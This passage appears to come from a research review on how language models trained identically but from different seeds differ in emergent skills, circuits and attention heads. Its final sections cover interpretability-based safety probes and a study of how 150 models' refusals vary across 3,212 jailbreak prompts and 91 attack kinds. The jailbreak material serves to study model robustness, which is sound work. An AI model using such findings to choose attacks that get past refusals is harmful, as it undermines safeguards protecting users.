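Success did not become more uniform with size in every task. Zhao and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. To turn "The dog that can bark will run" into a question, an English speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to get "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. The structure of other training sentences favored one rule or the other, and the test contained only questions for which the two rules give different results.

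When 90% of those other sentences favored the English rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy because they followed neither rule consistently. Six-layer models were more capable, but their results varied more between runs. Most scored 100%, but some learned the simpler rule just as thoroughly and scored 0%. Even when all of those sentences favored the English rule, some runs learned the simpler one.

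In the addition task, a failed run hasn't learned a rule that works on longer numbers, and a larger model is more likely to learn one. Here, both rules fit all the training questions perfectly, so there is no obvious reason why a larger model would be more likely to learn the correct one. More capacity can make runs more likely to learn a rule without making them all learn the same one.

### What remains of the two positions

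The threshold view is correct that a skill can require a minimum capacity, and that the difference between a model with the skill and one without it can be real. But the size at which a jump first appears should not be treated as that minimum. In Zhao and colleagues' addition task, models well below that size could learn the skill, but only a minority of runs did.

As the metric view holds, all-or-nothing scores exaggerate jumps in ability on any task with long answers, and small test sets can hide the weak abilities of small models. But a better metric will not necessarily make every skill predictable, because some clusters of runs remain when performance is measured by loss. A smooth average can also come from runs that each jumped at a different point.

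Nobody has measured how many of the well-known jumps in capability involve clusters of runs. Doing so would require training models with billions of parameters dozens of times at each of several sizes. The metric explanation could fully account for GPT-3's arithmetic even though it does not for the small addition models.

### The moment at which a skill appears

A run that lacks a skill at the end of training may have been unable to learn it, or may have needed more training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when learning occurred in the fifty PolyPythias runs, ten at each model size. For a given prompt, they searched each run's 154 saved checkpoints for the first one at which the model gave the correct next token the highest probability.

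In one task, the prompt contained a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs of each size succeeded, so the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes must have learned it too. Runs of the same size acquired the skill at very different points in training, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose steeply between two neighboring checkpoints. Checkpoints are usually 1,000 steps apart, or about two billion tokens, so the change may have been more gradual than it looks.

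The rise coincided with a change in attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. Before the skill appeared, the relevant heads spread their weight almost evenly. Afterwards, their attention was sparse, meaning that most of the weight fell on very few tokens. One head concentrated on the previous token and another on the token to be copied.

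A pattern that appears together with a skill need not be its cause, so Baherwani and colleagues ran a patching test:

1. They took the last checkpoint without the skill and the first checkpoint with it.
2. They gave both the same prompt and recorded the attention weights of every head in the later checkpoint.
3. They ran the earlier checkpoint again, replacing the attention weights of one head with the later ones and leaving all else unchanged.
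4. They repeated this for each head and ranked the heads by how much the replacement raised the probability of the correct token.
5. They replaced the weights of the top 16 heads together.

The last step recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints, while fewer heads had a weaker effect. The earlier checkpoint could therefore already use the right tokens once its heads attended to them, and its main limitation was in finding them.

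The results were similar for three other tasks: repeating the second half of a split word, continuing a numbered list, and naming the right person in a sentence about two people. The last task was harder, and most runs at around 124 million parameters had not learned it by the end of training. In the example the researchers examined, an attention head at first gave much of its weight to the wrong name, "John", and later moved most of it to "Mary".

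Each of these tests used a single prompt. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts for copying, a given run learned them at different times, so the timing depends on the prompt as well as the skill. They also compared the top 16 heads for pairs of prompts in seven runs of the largest model. On average, 23% of the heads that appeared on at least one list appeared on both, compared with 5% expected by chance. In one run the overlap was only 7%. The runs seem to reuse some heads across copying prompts, but less consistently than a single prompt suggests.

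The search for the first successful checkpoint also assumes that a run never loses a skill. Baherwani and colleagues confirmed this for their tasks. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a counterexample in a related measure. In a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the strength of the attention pattern for copying repeated text fell from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training.

### Learning the rows of a table in different orders

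In ordinary text, nobody knows the ideal attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues therefore designed a task in which they did. The model reads 16 random bits, each 0 or 1, and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A table A with 16 rows lists which three inputs matter for each output, so the task is to compute

f(x) = Ax mod 2.

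Finding two of the three inputs for a row of this linear map doesn't help a network, because the third still makes the output odd or even with equal probability. The network can only guess, with a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, until it learns the whole row, after which the loss is close to zero.

The total loss of a one-layer transformer stayed level for long periods and dropped in steps. In the step the researchers examined closely, two attention heads together learned a single row of the table. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Michaud and colleagues had used parity tasks with unequal frequencies, and networks learned them roughly in order of frequency. In this table, every row appears equally often and has three entries, so the data does not favor learning one row before another.

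If a run has learned k rows, its average loss on the output bits is about

(1 − k/16) ln 2.

Two runs that have each learned eight of the 16 rows both have a loss of 0.35. There are 12,870 ways to choose eight rows out of 16, and if all are equally likely, the two runs will have only about four rows in common. The loss shows how many rows a run has learned but not which ones. This difference between the runs disappears once both have learned all 16 rows.

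With 32 input bits instead of 16, runs could learn almost no tables within 10,000 steps, except those in which each output depended on just one input or on all of them. The hardest tables were those in which an output depended on about half of the inputs, which is also where the number of possible patterns is largest (about 600 million for 16 inputs out of 32). When the researchers artificially raised each head's attention to the correct inputs, the 16-bit task became easy almost at once, which confirms that the difficulty was in finding the pattern.

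More attention heads also helped. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that heads learn patterns independently, so having more of them makes it more likely that at least one learns the right pattern. If each head had a 10% chance of learning a pattern in time, a run would have a 57% chance of success with 8 heads and a 97% chance with 32. This resembles the calculation for hidden units by Ben Arous and colleagues, and it would explain why the share of successful runs rises gradually with size. It is still a hypothesis for language models, because their heads depend on one another and the patterns change with the text.

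### Where the seed matters most

Suppose that a run has a skill with probability q. The probability that exactly one of two runs has the skill is 2q(1 − q). The relative variance R is (1 − q)/q for having the skill and q/(1 − q) for lacking it.

| Share of runs with the skill | Probability that two runs differ | R for having the skill | R for lacking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9 | 0.11 |
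| 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.01 | 99 |

The seed therefore matters little for models too small to learn a skill, most at sizes where some runs succeed and others fail, and less again when nearly all runs succeed. Zhao and colleagues saw this whole sequence in counting, where the cluster of failed runs disappeared at the largest sizes, although some runs still failed. When failures become rarer, their relative variance grows, as it did for the errors of Hutter's learner.

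Training time has a similar effect. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language until they could copy repeated sequences. The first run learned to do so after 5,650 steps and the last after 7,400, so the skill was run-specific only between those two points. Part of the variation between finished models may therefore reflect when the developer stopped training.

The width of this window differs greatly between skills. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied the attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The number of training tokens needed before these heads form was proportional to

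B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is their length. Model size had no significant effect, and three seeds gave nearly the same result in each of six set-ups. This skill is useful in almost any text and appears very early, whereas most of the tasks studied by Baherwani and colleagues appeared later and much less regularly.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also reports that different models acquire capabilities in a similar order. The researchers tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation between the orders was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic came late. The orders agreed considerably less when the researchers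 set the threshold relative to each model's best score.

This is compatible with random orders at a finer scale. Liu and colleagues compared checkpoints about 20 billion tokens apart, so they could not detect smaller differences in timing. Their tasks also varied widely in difficulty, while the rows of the linear map did not. Difficulty and usefulness can determine the rough order in which skills appear, while the order of similar skills remains random.

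The training method may also determine whether all runs acquire a skill or only some do. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a small transformer with 40 seeds to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. Some runs learned the general rule thousands of passes through the data earlier than others. When the researchers added layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a similar scale, and used smaller batches, the model learned about 30 times faster and the differences between seeds vanished. In an image classifier, all 40 runs followed the same course, but when the researchers trained it without two standard stabilizing features, some runs took about 3,500 steps to learn and others about 7,300.

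Larger models and better methods make a given skill more reliable, but they also make harder skills possible to learn. In the weighted skill model, these harder skills are now near the frontier, where some runs succeed and others fail. A developer who trains only one model at the largest size cannot tell whether it lacks such a skill because of limited capacity or bad luck.

A few extra runs would only partly answer that question. If each run had a 74% chance of success, ten runs would still all succeed about one time in twenty. The ten successes out of ten at 160 million parameters are therefore compatible with failure in a quarter of all runs. Even 80 successes out of 80 would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 4%.

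## Whether independently trained networks contain the same circuits

Two training runs may produce networks that have the same skill but carry it out in different ways. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behavior by how its parts work, usually find a circuit in one trained network and hope that other networks contain it too. According to the universality hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar circuits and similar features, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a curved edge in a photograph. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, researchers could catalogue features in a kind of periodic table. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a few important networks and hope that developers did not replace them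 every year.

### Strong and weak universality

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) divides the universality hypothesis into two claims. Strong universality is the claim that all similarly trained networks develop the same features and circuits. Weak universality is the claim that all networks follow common principles, but each implements them with a somewhat arbitrary set of features and circuits.

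They tested both claims on tasks whose possible solutions they could list. One task was addition on a clock with 113 hours. A network can solve it by turning numbers into rotations. For some whole number k, the frequency, it represents a as a rotation by ka/113 of a full turn and b as a rotation by kb/113. The two rotations together give the rotation for a + b. Each candidate answer c then receives the score

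2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Any k from 1 to 56 works. But with a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores only 0.003 less than the right one. Adding the scores for several frequencies widens this gap, because they all peak at the right answer but have different runners-up. A network that used five frequencies could choose from about 3.8 million sets, and all of them would implement the same algorithm.

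The main task was to combine two rearrangements of five objects and name the result, which is one of 120 possible rearrangements. Here matrices take the place of rotations. A representation is a consistent way of replacing rearrangements with matrices, and a network can use six basic ones for this task. The simplest replaces each rearrangement with +1 or −1, depending on whether it takes an even or odd number of swaps. This only narrows the answer to 60 candidates, so a network also needs a larger representation.

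Chughtai and colleagues analyzed networks with two architectures, trained on seven such tasks, and found that all of them used the same general algorithm. In one network, removing the products of 4×4 matrices from the internal signals raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. But across 50 runs of the rearrangement task, the networks differed in how many representations they learned and which ones. Most often a network learned two, typically the ±1 representation and one with 4×4 matrices. Some learned others, and none learned the largest.

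This supports weak universality and contradicts strong universality. But the choice was not uniformly random. The ±1 representation consistently came first, and one 4×4 representation was more common than another of the same size, although the rarer one performs better for weights of a given total size. A researcher could estimate how often each circuit occurs from many runs, but could not tell from a single network which circuits another one contains.

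Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied how the initial weights determine which of several possible circuits a transformer learns. The task was to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This takes one head that attends to the previous token and another, in a later layer, that finds the match. A transformer with three layers and one head per layer can therefore solve the task with layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. They varied the starting values of two parameters and recorded which circuit formed.

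The circuit in layers 2 and 3 won when its own parts started out strong, as one might expect. But the circuit in layers 1 and 2 also needed a strong start for a parameter that belongs only to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that the circuits interfere with one another. Those in layers 1 and 2 and in layers 1 and 3 use the first layer in the same way and can develop together, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both. If it starts strong, it may suppress the circuit in layers 1 and 3 and so allow the one in layers 1 and 2 to develop. At some borders between outcomes, a tiny change in the initial weights changed which circuit won. Predicting the circuit from the initial weights was therefore hard even in a model with three heads.

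### What counts as the same circuit

Nobody has a complete list of possible solutions for language models, so researchers must first decide when two circuits count as the same. Comparing weights one by one does not work, because different weights can compute the same function.

Suppose one part of a network sends the numbers (3, 1) to another part, which multiplies them by its weights (2, 1) and adds the products to get 7. If we permute the signal and the weights by swapping the two numbers in each, the result is 1·1 + 3·2, which is still 7. If we instead rotate the original signal and weights by 90 degrees, which changes (x, y) to (−y, x), the signal becomes (−1, 3), the weights become (−1, 2), and the result is again 7. The three networks have different internal numbers but can't be distinguished by their inputs and outputs. Their parts are not interchangeable, though, because the original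 weights (2, 1) would give 5 for the permuted signal and 1 for the rotated one.

Permutations are possible wherever a layer has interchangeable units or attention heads. The number of possible orders for a layer of 1,000 units has 2,568 digits. Rotations are possible only where the network does not process each number separately. Many units replace negative numbers with zero, so if a rotation produced (−1, 3), they would change it to (0, 3), and reversing the rotation would not recover the original numbers. In a transformer, rotations are possible in the residual stream, apart from details of how the network normalizes its signals. The residual stream is a running total of signals for each token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it.

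Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways circuits in two networks may correspond. They may do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at the same depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy the same region of weight space. Trott regards doing the same job as the minimum for correspondence.

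Separate training runs can develop the same kind of attention head at about the same time but in different layers. Trott examined 1-back heads, which direct attention to the preceding token, in nine PolyPythias runs at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in each run, Trott recorded the largest average share of attention that any head gave to the preceding token. This share rose sharply around step 1,000. Its curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same size and 0.95 between runs of different sizes. But in the smallest models, the heads appeared in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others.

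Curves with a correlation of 0.99 could still differ in timing, because they all start low and end high, and the checkpoints around the rise are hundreds of steps apart. Attending to the previous token is also a more basic skill than the copying tasks that Baherwani and colleagues studied, and the timing of those tasks varied far more. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test what the networks use that attention for.

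### Matching attention heads across 1,210 runs

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested whether every attention head in one run has a counterpart in the other runs. They trained small language models in 26 configurations, with 2 to 12 layers and at most 124 million parameters. They repeated 24 of them 50 times each and the two largest five times each.

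They compared attention patterns instead of weights. A table of how a head divides its attention among the tokens of a text does not depend on the order of a network's units or on the directions of its internal signals, so tables from two runs are directly comparable. Bali and colleagues calculated the stability of a head in four steps:

1. They gave the same text to two runs and computed the cosine similarity of the two heads' tables, which is 1 if the tables are identical and 0 if they do not overlap.
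2. They averaged this similarity over 100 texts.
3. They repeated the comparison with every head in the same layer of the second run and kept the highest average.
4. They averaged these best matches over all the other runs.

In an eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth and rose again towards the end. The models with eight and twelve layers all had their least stable layer between 40% and 80% of the way through, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly, so most of the unmatched heads had no close match in other layers either.

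A score of 0.70 shows less agreement than it may seem to, because heads with quite different functions also score well above zero. Take one head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far, and another that attends only to the previous token. For a text of n tokens, the similarity of their tables is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/n),

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens, 0.42 for 20 and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as texts grow from 5 to 50 tokens. They attribute the drop to the greater variety of relations between tokens in longer texts, but this property of the measure could account for part of it.

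The dip in the middle layers has a similar complication. Heads in early and late layers are more like the other heads in their own layer, so a good match for them is easier to find. Middle heads are more distinctive and score high only if another run has learned something more specific.

The optimizer also affected stability. Half of the configurations used Adam, and the other half used AdamW, which adds weight decay, shrinking all weights slightly at every step. Stability was clearly higher with AdamW in the models with 8 and 12 layers and in all attention-only models, but only a little higher in shallower standard models. Perplexity hardly changed, so the models predicted text about equally well with either optimizer. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights make heads less stable. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights, which help determine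 where a head attends, tended to be less stable, although in one case the correlation was almost zero. AdamW is already a common choice for training large language models, so many of them may have this benefit.

The residual stream varied less between runs than the heads did. Bali and colleagues measured it with centered kernel alignment, which checks whether inputs that produce similar signals in one network also produce similar signals in another, and which isn't affected by rotating the signals. This measure and the head scores use different scales, so the results don't show how much steadier the residual stream is. They also warn that such measures can mislead. But the difference makes sense, because the residual stream contains the sum of the heads' outputs. If three heads contribute 2, 3 and 5 in one run and 4, 4 and 2 in another, the total is 10 in both.

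### Features that match after a rotation

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) makes the stronger claim that networks differing only in their seed compute the same function but represent their features in residual-stream directions that differ by a random rotation.

The main evidence comes from nine PolyPythias training runs of a 70-million-parameter model. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal signals of one run. This auxiliary network represents each signal as a combination of a few features from a long list. Its encoder detects which features are present, and its decoder rebuilds the signal from them. Explained variance measures the accuracy of the rebuilt signals, and is 1 if they are perfect and 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average signal.

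When McCann applied this autoencoder to the other eight runs, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the place in the network. McCann then used one batch of text to calculate the rotation that best aligned each run's signals with those of the first run. This correction alone raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that individual features match. In a much smaller model, McCann found that an autoencoder also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real signals. A rotation that only aligned the overall shape of the signals could therefore give good reconstruction. A stricter test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both runs. The average correlation of feature activity rose from between 0.01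 and 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, when 15% to 51% of features exceeded 0.5. So the rotation explains a good part of the difference between runs, but many features still have no close counterpart.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When each run had its own autoencoder, the decoders' feature directions matched across runs with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers, without being rotated into alignment. A random rotation should have turned these directions too, and among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match for a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.16. However, the autoencoders may all have started from the same random weights and stayed close to them, which would make the high similarity uninformative.

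### Agreement at one level and disagreement at another

The claim that features match up to a rotation is compatible with the finding that many heads have no good match. A rotation aligns the combined signals in the residual stream, while Bali and colleagues' scores compare the individual heads that produce those signals. Two networks can have similar combined signals even if their heads contribute different parts of them.

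In one of McCann's own experiments, five small transformers learned to check sequences of brackets. McCann aligned their weights as closely as possible, and most of the aligned networks gave nearly the same outputs as the first. McCann then removed each component in turn and measured the damage, which correlated only moderately between networks (0.52 to 0.69). After a rotation, the networks' signals agreed far better than their components' roles did.

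The regular schedule of 1-back heads is compatible with both results, since it requires only that each run develop at least one such head somewhere in the network. A very useful and simple head may appear in every run while the more specialized heads around it differ. The presence and rough timing of common heads vary little between runs, but the full set of heads is run-specific.

These results don't establish what happens in larger models. In Trott's comparison, which included models of up to 410 million parameters, the timing of 1-back heads agreed more closely between larger models. Bali and colleagues, whose largest model had 124 million parameters, found that heads diverged more in deeper models.

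### Variation that comes from the search

Finding different circuits in two networks does not necessarily mean that the networks differ, because the methods that find circuits are unreliable. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using networks whose weights stayed fixed. They used a program that removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal noticeably harms the output. The task was again to copy from a repeated sequence. They tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they used five sets of inputs, four with tokens of different frequency and one mixed, and ran three searches per set, which gave 75 circuits in total.

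The program found different circuits for rare and common tokens, but this doesn't show that the models had a separate mechanism for each. Connections it found for only one frequency range also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most ranges preserved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same range produced different circuits that did the same job.

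Redundancy explains how this can happen. If either of two routes through a network is enough for a task, the program can remove the first one it tests without much harm, but it must then keep the other. Testing them in the opposite order would give the other circuit. To check that their method can detect real differences, Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure.

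*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that exchanging a few of the examples that define a task can change the circuit a program finds in the same network. In its standard version for image classifiers, the method deletes each example with probability 0.6, searches for a circuit with the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps only the components that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits. A theorem then guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the decision to keep them.

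On ordinary photographs, the resulting circuits were about half as large as the usual ones and classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83%. These accuracies overstate how well the circuits classify, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class and could score 100% by assigning every image to that class. The guarantee also applies only to a single network, not to a second run of the same training.

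A researcher therefore also has to repeat the search within each network before attributing a difference to the seed. If two searches in one network share 60% of their connections, and searches in two different networks also share 60%, there is no sign that the seed mattered. Bali and colleagues' head scores largely avoid this problem because calculating an attention table requires no search, though the scores still depend on the choice of texts. Sparse autoencoders still have the problem, because autoencoders with different random starting weights can learn different features, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*. They also observe that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in its training.

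### Safety tools built on one network

Some safety tools work on a network's internal signals. A probe reads the residual stream to detect, for example, whether a model is being deceptive, and a steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that a developer adds to the stream to change the model's behavior. These tools do not require universality if the developer uses them only on the network they were made for, since every copy of that network has the same weights. A problem arises when the developer trains a replacement. In the example with two numbers, the old weights read 1 from the rotated signal when the correct value was 7. A probe in the same position would keep producing plausible numbers, and the developer would have no sign that they were wrong.

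Steering vectors have the same weakness. McCann made three for one PolyPythias run, based on sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other runs. They altered the outputs of those runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they altered the original run's, so even the right strength did not carry over. McCann expects that rotating the vectors first would solve this, but for large models offers evidence only that the unrotated vectors fail.

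A tool fitted to a network can also stop working when that network is trained further. In one run, an autoencoder trained at step 3,000 had an explained variance of −0.86 at the final step, and 0.73 after a rotation. This result comes from a single pair of checkpoints far apart in training. Fine-tuning usually changes a network much less, and McCann cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on a base model needed only slight adjustment to work on its chat version.

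After a new training run, a developer should therefore refit the tool and test it on cases with known answers. The developer can start by fitting a rotation, which takes little compute. Even if the rotation fits well overall, a probe that depends on one feature may fail, because that feature may have no counterpart in the new network. If the tool relies on particular heads, the developer has to locate them again, and those in the middle layers are the least stable. A claim about a whole type of network needs evidence from more than one network. Bali and colleagues give the example of a model trained on medical data, where a circuit that seems to explain a diagnosis may reflect the disease or may be an accident of one seed. Only more training runs can show which it is.

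## How refusal and misalignment differ between identically trained models

Differences between circuits matter for safety only if they change what a model does. Refusal is a good behavior to check for such changes, because developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests and measure how often they refuse. A model's refusal profile lists its refusal rate on each test prompt, while its average refusal rate combines those rates into a single number.

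Two models can have the same average refusal rate but different refusal profiles across prompts, or similar profiles but different averages. Suppose one model refuses four prompts 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, and another refuses them 10%, 10%, 90% and 90% of the time. Both average 50%, but their profiles have a correlation of −1. Models with rates of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% and of 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% average 60% and 40%, but their profiles have a correlation of 1. The correlation measures whether two models refuse the same prompts more often than others, and does not depend on how often they refuse overall.

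### Refusal profiles in 150 models

The largest comparison, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026), starts from DataDecide, a public collection of language models. DataDecide covers 25 data recipes, each consisting of a training corpus and the filtering and mixing choices that produced it. For each recipe, it includes three complete pretraining runs of a one-billion-parameter model. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, these models learned to predict 100 billion tokens of text.

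The researchers then gave all 75 models the same post-training, a shorter stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They post-trained each model twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. Jailbreaks are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals. A separate language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal or not.

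Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of a refusal rate, so even two identical models would not have perfectly correlated measurements. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a standard formula:

r_corrected = r / √(ρ_a ρ_b)

Here r is the measured correlation between models a and b. The reliability ρ_a is the correlation expected between two separate measurements of model a, and ρ_b is the same for model b. If r is 0.930 and both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.984.

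| What the two models share | Correlation of profiles | Prompts that usually work on one model and also on the other | Leads that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| Recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

In the third column, a prompt "usually works" if the model fails to refuse it at least nine times in ten. The last column compares 91 kinds of attack. It gives the chance that two kinds whose success rates differ by 10 to 20 percentage points against the first model rank in the opposite order against the second.

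Almost all the disagreement appears when the pretraining run changes, and changing the recipe as well adds little. The correlations had the same order in each of the 25 recipes. They also give a rough division of the variance within a profile, if we assume that a model's rate on a prompt is the sum of four independent parts: one common to all models, one from the recipe, one from the pretraining run and one from the post-training seed. The correlation between two models is then the share of variance that comes from the parts they have in common. The common part accounts for 77.9% of the variance, the recipe for 3.2%, the pretraining run for 17.3% and the post-training seed for 1.6%, so the pretraining run accounts for nearly four fifths of the variance that is not common to all models.

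The common part is large because some prompts succeed against almost any model and others against almost none. Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract these general effects for 1,212 of the prompts. After the subtraction, the correlation stayed at 0.95 between models from one pretraining run, but dropped to 0.42 between separate runs of one recipe and 0.37 between different recipes.

A model's profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 runs and looked for the most similar profile among the models with the other post-training seed. They found the right run every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 random prompts. When they left a run out of the reference set and tried to identify its recipe, they succeeded in only 24 of 50 cases.

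A tester's list of successful attacks therefore describes one run more than a way of training. The most successful of the 91 kinds of attack was the same for 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs from separate runs of the same recipe. Complete reversals were rare, however. On average, two separate runs had about seven prompts out of 3,211 that one model refused at least 90% of the time and the other refused at most 10% of the time.

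The judge made many mistakes, mostly by labelling refusals as compliance. It put the average compliance rate at 53%, which a correction based on human labels lowered to 28%. Such errors could have exaggerated the agreement between models from the same run, because those models write nearly identical answers and the judge may mislabel them in the same way. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model wrote them. With their labels, the uncorrected correlations averaged 0.64 within a run and 0.48 between runs. The difference of 0.16 has a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.29, so the human labels confirm that there is a difference but leave its size uncertain.

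### Repeating a run with the same seed

In DataDecide, the seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the data. If the seed accounted for all the differences between runs, a developer could recreate a model's refusal profile by training again with the same seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and starting weights.

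In a short test, the weights of two runs with the same seed differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps, probably because of rounding noise in the hardware. At the end of a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original's as the weights of runs with different seeds are from each other.

Refusal profiles differed almost as much between runs with the same seed as between runs with different seeds. The average correlation between models from the original run and its two reruns was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models from one run. The small difference between 0.844 and 0.814 may be partly due to chance. The first rerun also had correlations of about 0.83 with two runs that used different seeds, so it may just have been a more typical run. On harmless prompts, runs with the same seed agreed slightly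 less than runs with different seeds.

The researchers also trained one model that shared only the initial weights with the original run and another that shared only its data order. Neither kind of sharing made a detectable difference. The average correlation was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for runs that shared neither.

The models from one pretraining run therefore share the weights that the run happened to produce. A developer who wants to keep a tested profile has to keep those weights, because the seed is not enough to recover them. This evidence comes from a single recipe and a handful of runs, and its error bars account for variation across prompts but not across runs.

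### The average depends more on the recipe

Across the 150 models, the recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the average compliance rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. The recipe may therefore be the largest influence on how many prompts succeed, though it hardly affects which ones do.

These shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. When Chang and colleagues used a different judge, the recipe's share fell to 23% and the pretraining run's rose to 49%. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, the pretraining run accounted for 72%. The recipe's stronger influence on the average was therefore found with only one judge and one kind of prompt.

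The relative variance R lets us compare the average and the profile with the loss on a common scale. For the loss on unseen text, the standard deviation between pretraining runs was 0.0125 and the mean was about 2.66 for the main recipe, so R is about 0.00002. For the average rate of compliance, by the judge's labels, the standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points and the mean was 52.8%, so R is about 0.003. For a single prompt, the division of variance above implies a typical standard deviation of about 14 points, so R is about 0.07 if we use the same mean. On this scale, the average rate of compliance is more than a hundred times as variable as the loss, and compliance on a typical prompt is more variable still.

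A standard deviation of 2.7 points is also too large to come from independent differences on individual prompts, because averaging 3,212 independent deviations of 14 points would leave a spread of only 0.25 points. Some runs must therefore be slightly more compliant across many prompts. A correlation of only about 0.035 between prompts would produce the 2.7-point spread, just as weak correlations between skills made the total vary in the model of 10,000 skills.

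This shared variation makes recipes harder to compare. The recipes' averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model's average was typically 3.4 points from its recipe's. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training seed each reduces the typical error to 2.0 points, while using one pretraining run with four post-training seeds reduces it only to 2.9. Reducing it to one point would take about 12 pretraining runs.

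It is unclear whether these differences between runs shrink as models grow. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison for one recipe with smaller models. Profiles from separate runs had a correlation of 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at one billion. The smaller models complied with most prompts, so their profiles had less room to vary, which makes the sizes hard to compare. Three sizes with three runs each are also too few to establish a trend, and no one has published the same comparison for models with many billions of parameters.

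### Changing the safety data

All these results come from experiments that kept the post-training data fixed. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number from other public collections. Models from separate pretraining runs again agreed less (0.79) than models from the same run (0.97), so the effect of the pretraining run does not depend on one set of safety examples.

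But the new examples changed the profiles more than a new pretraining run did. The profiles of two models from the same pretraining run, one trained on each set of safety examples, had a correlation of only 0.56. The average compliance rate also fell from 49% to 25% by the judge's labels. Nearly all of the lost agreement was on one of the two sources of prompts, where the correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.82 on the other. This may be because the original safety examples included training prompts from the source with the lower correlation, and the replacements did not.

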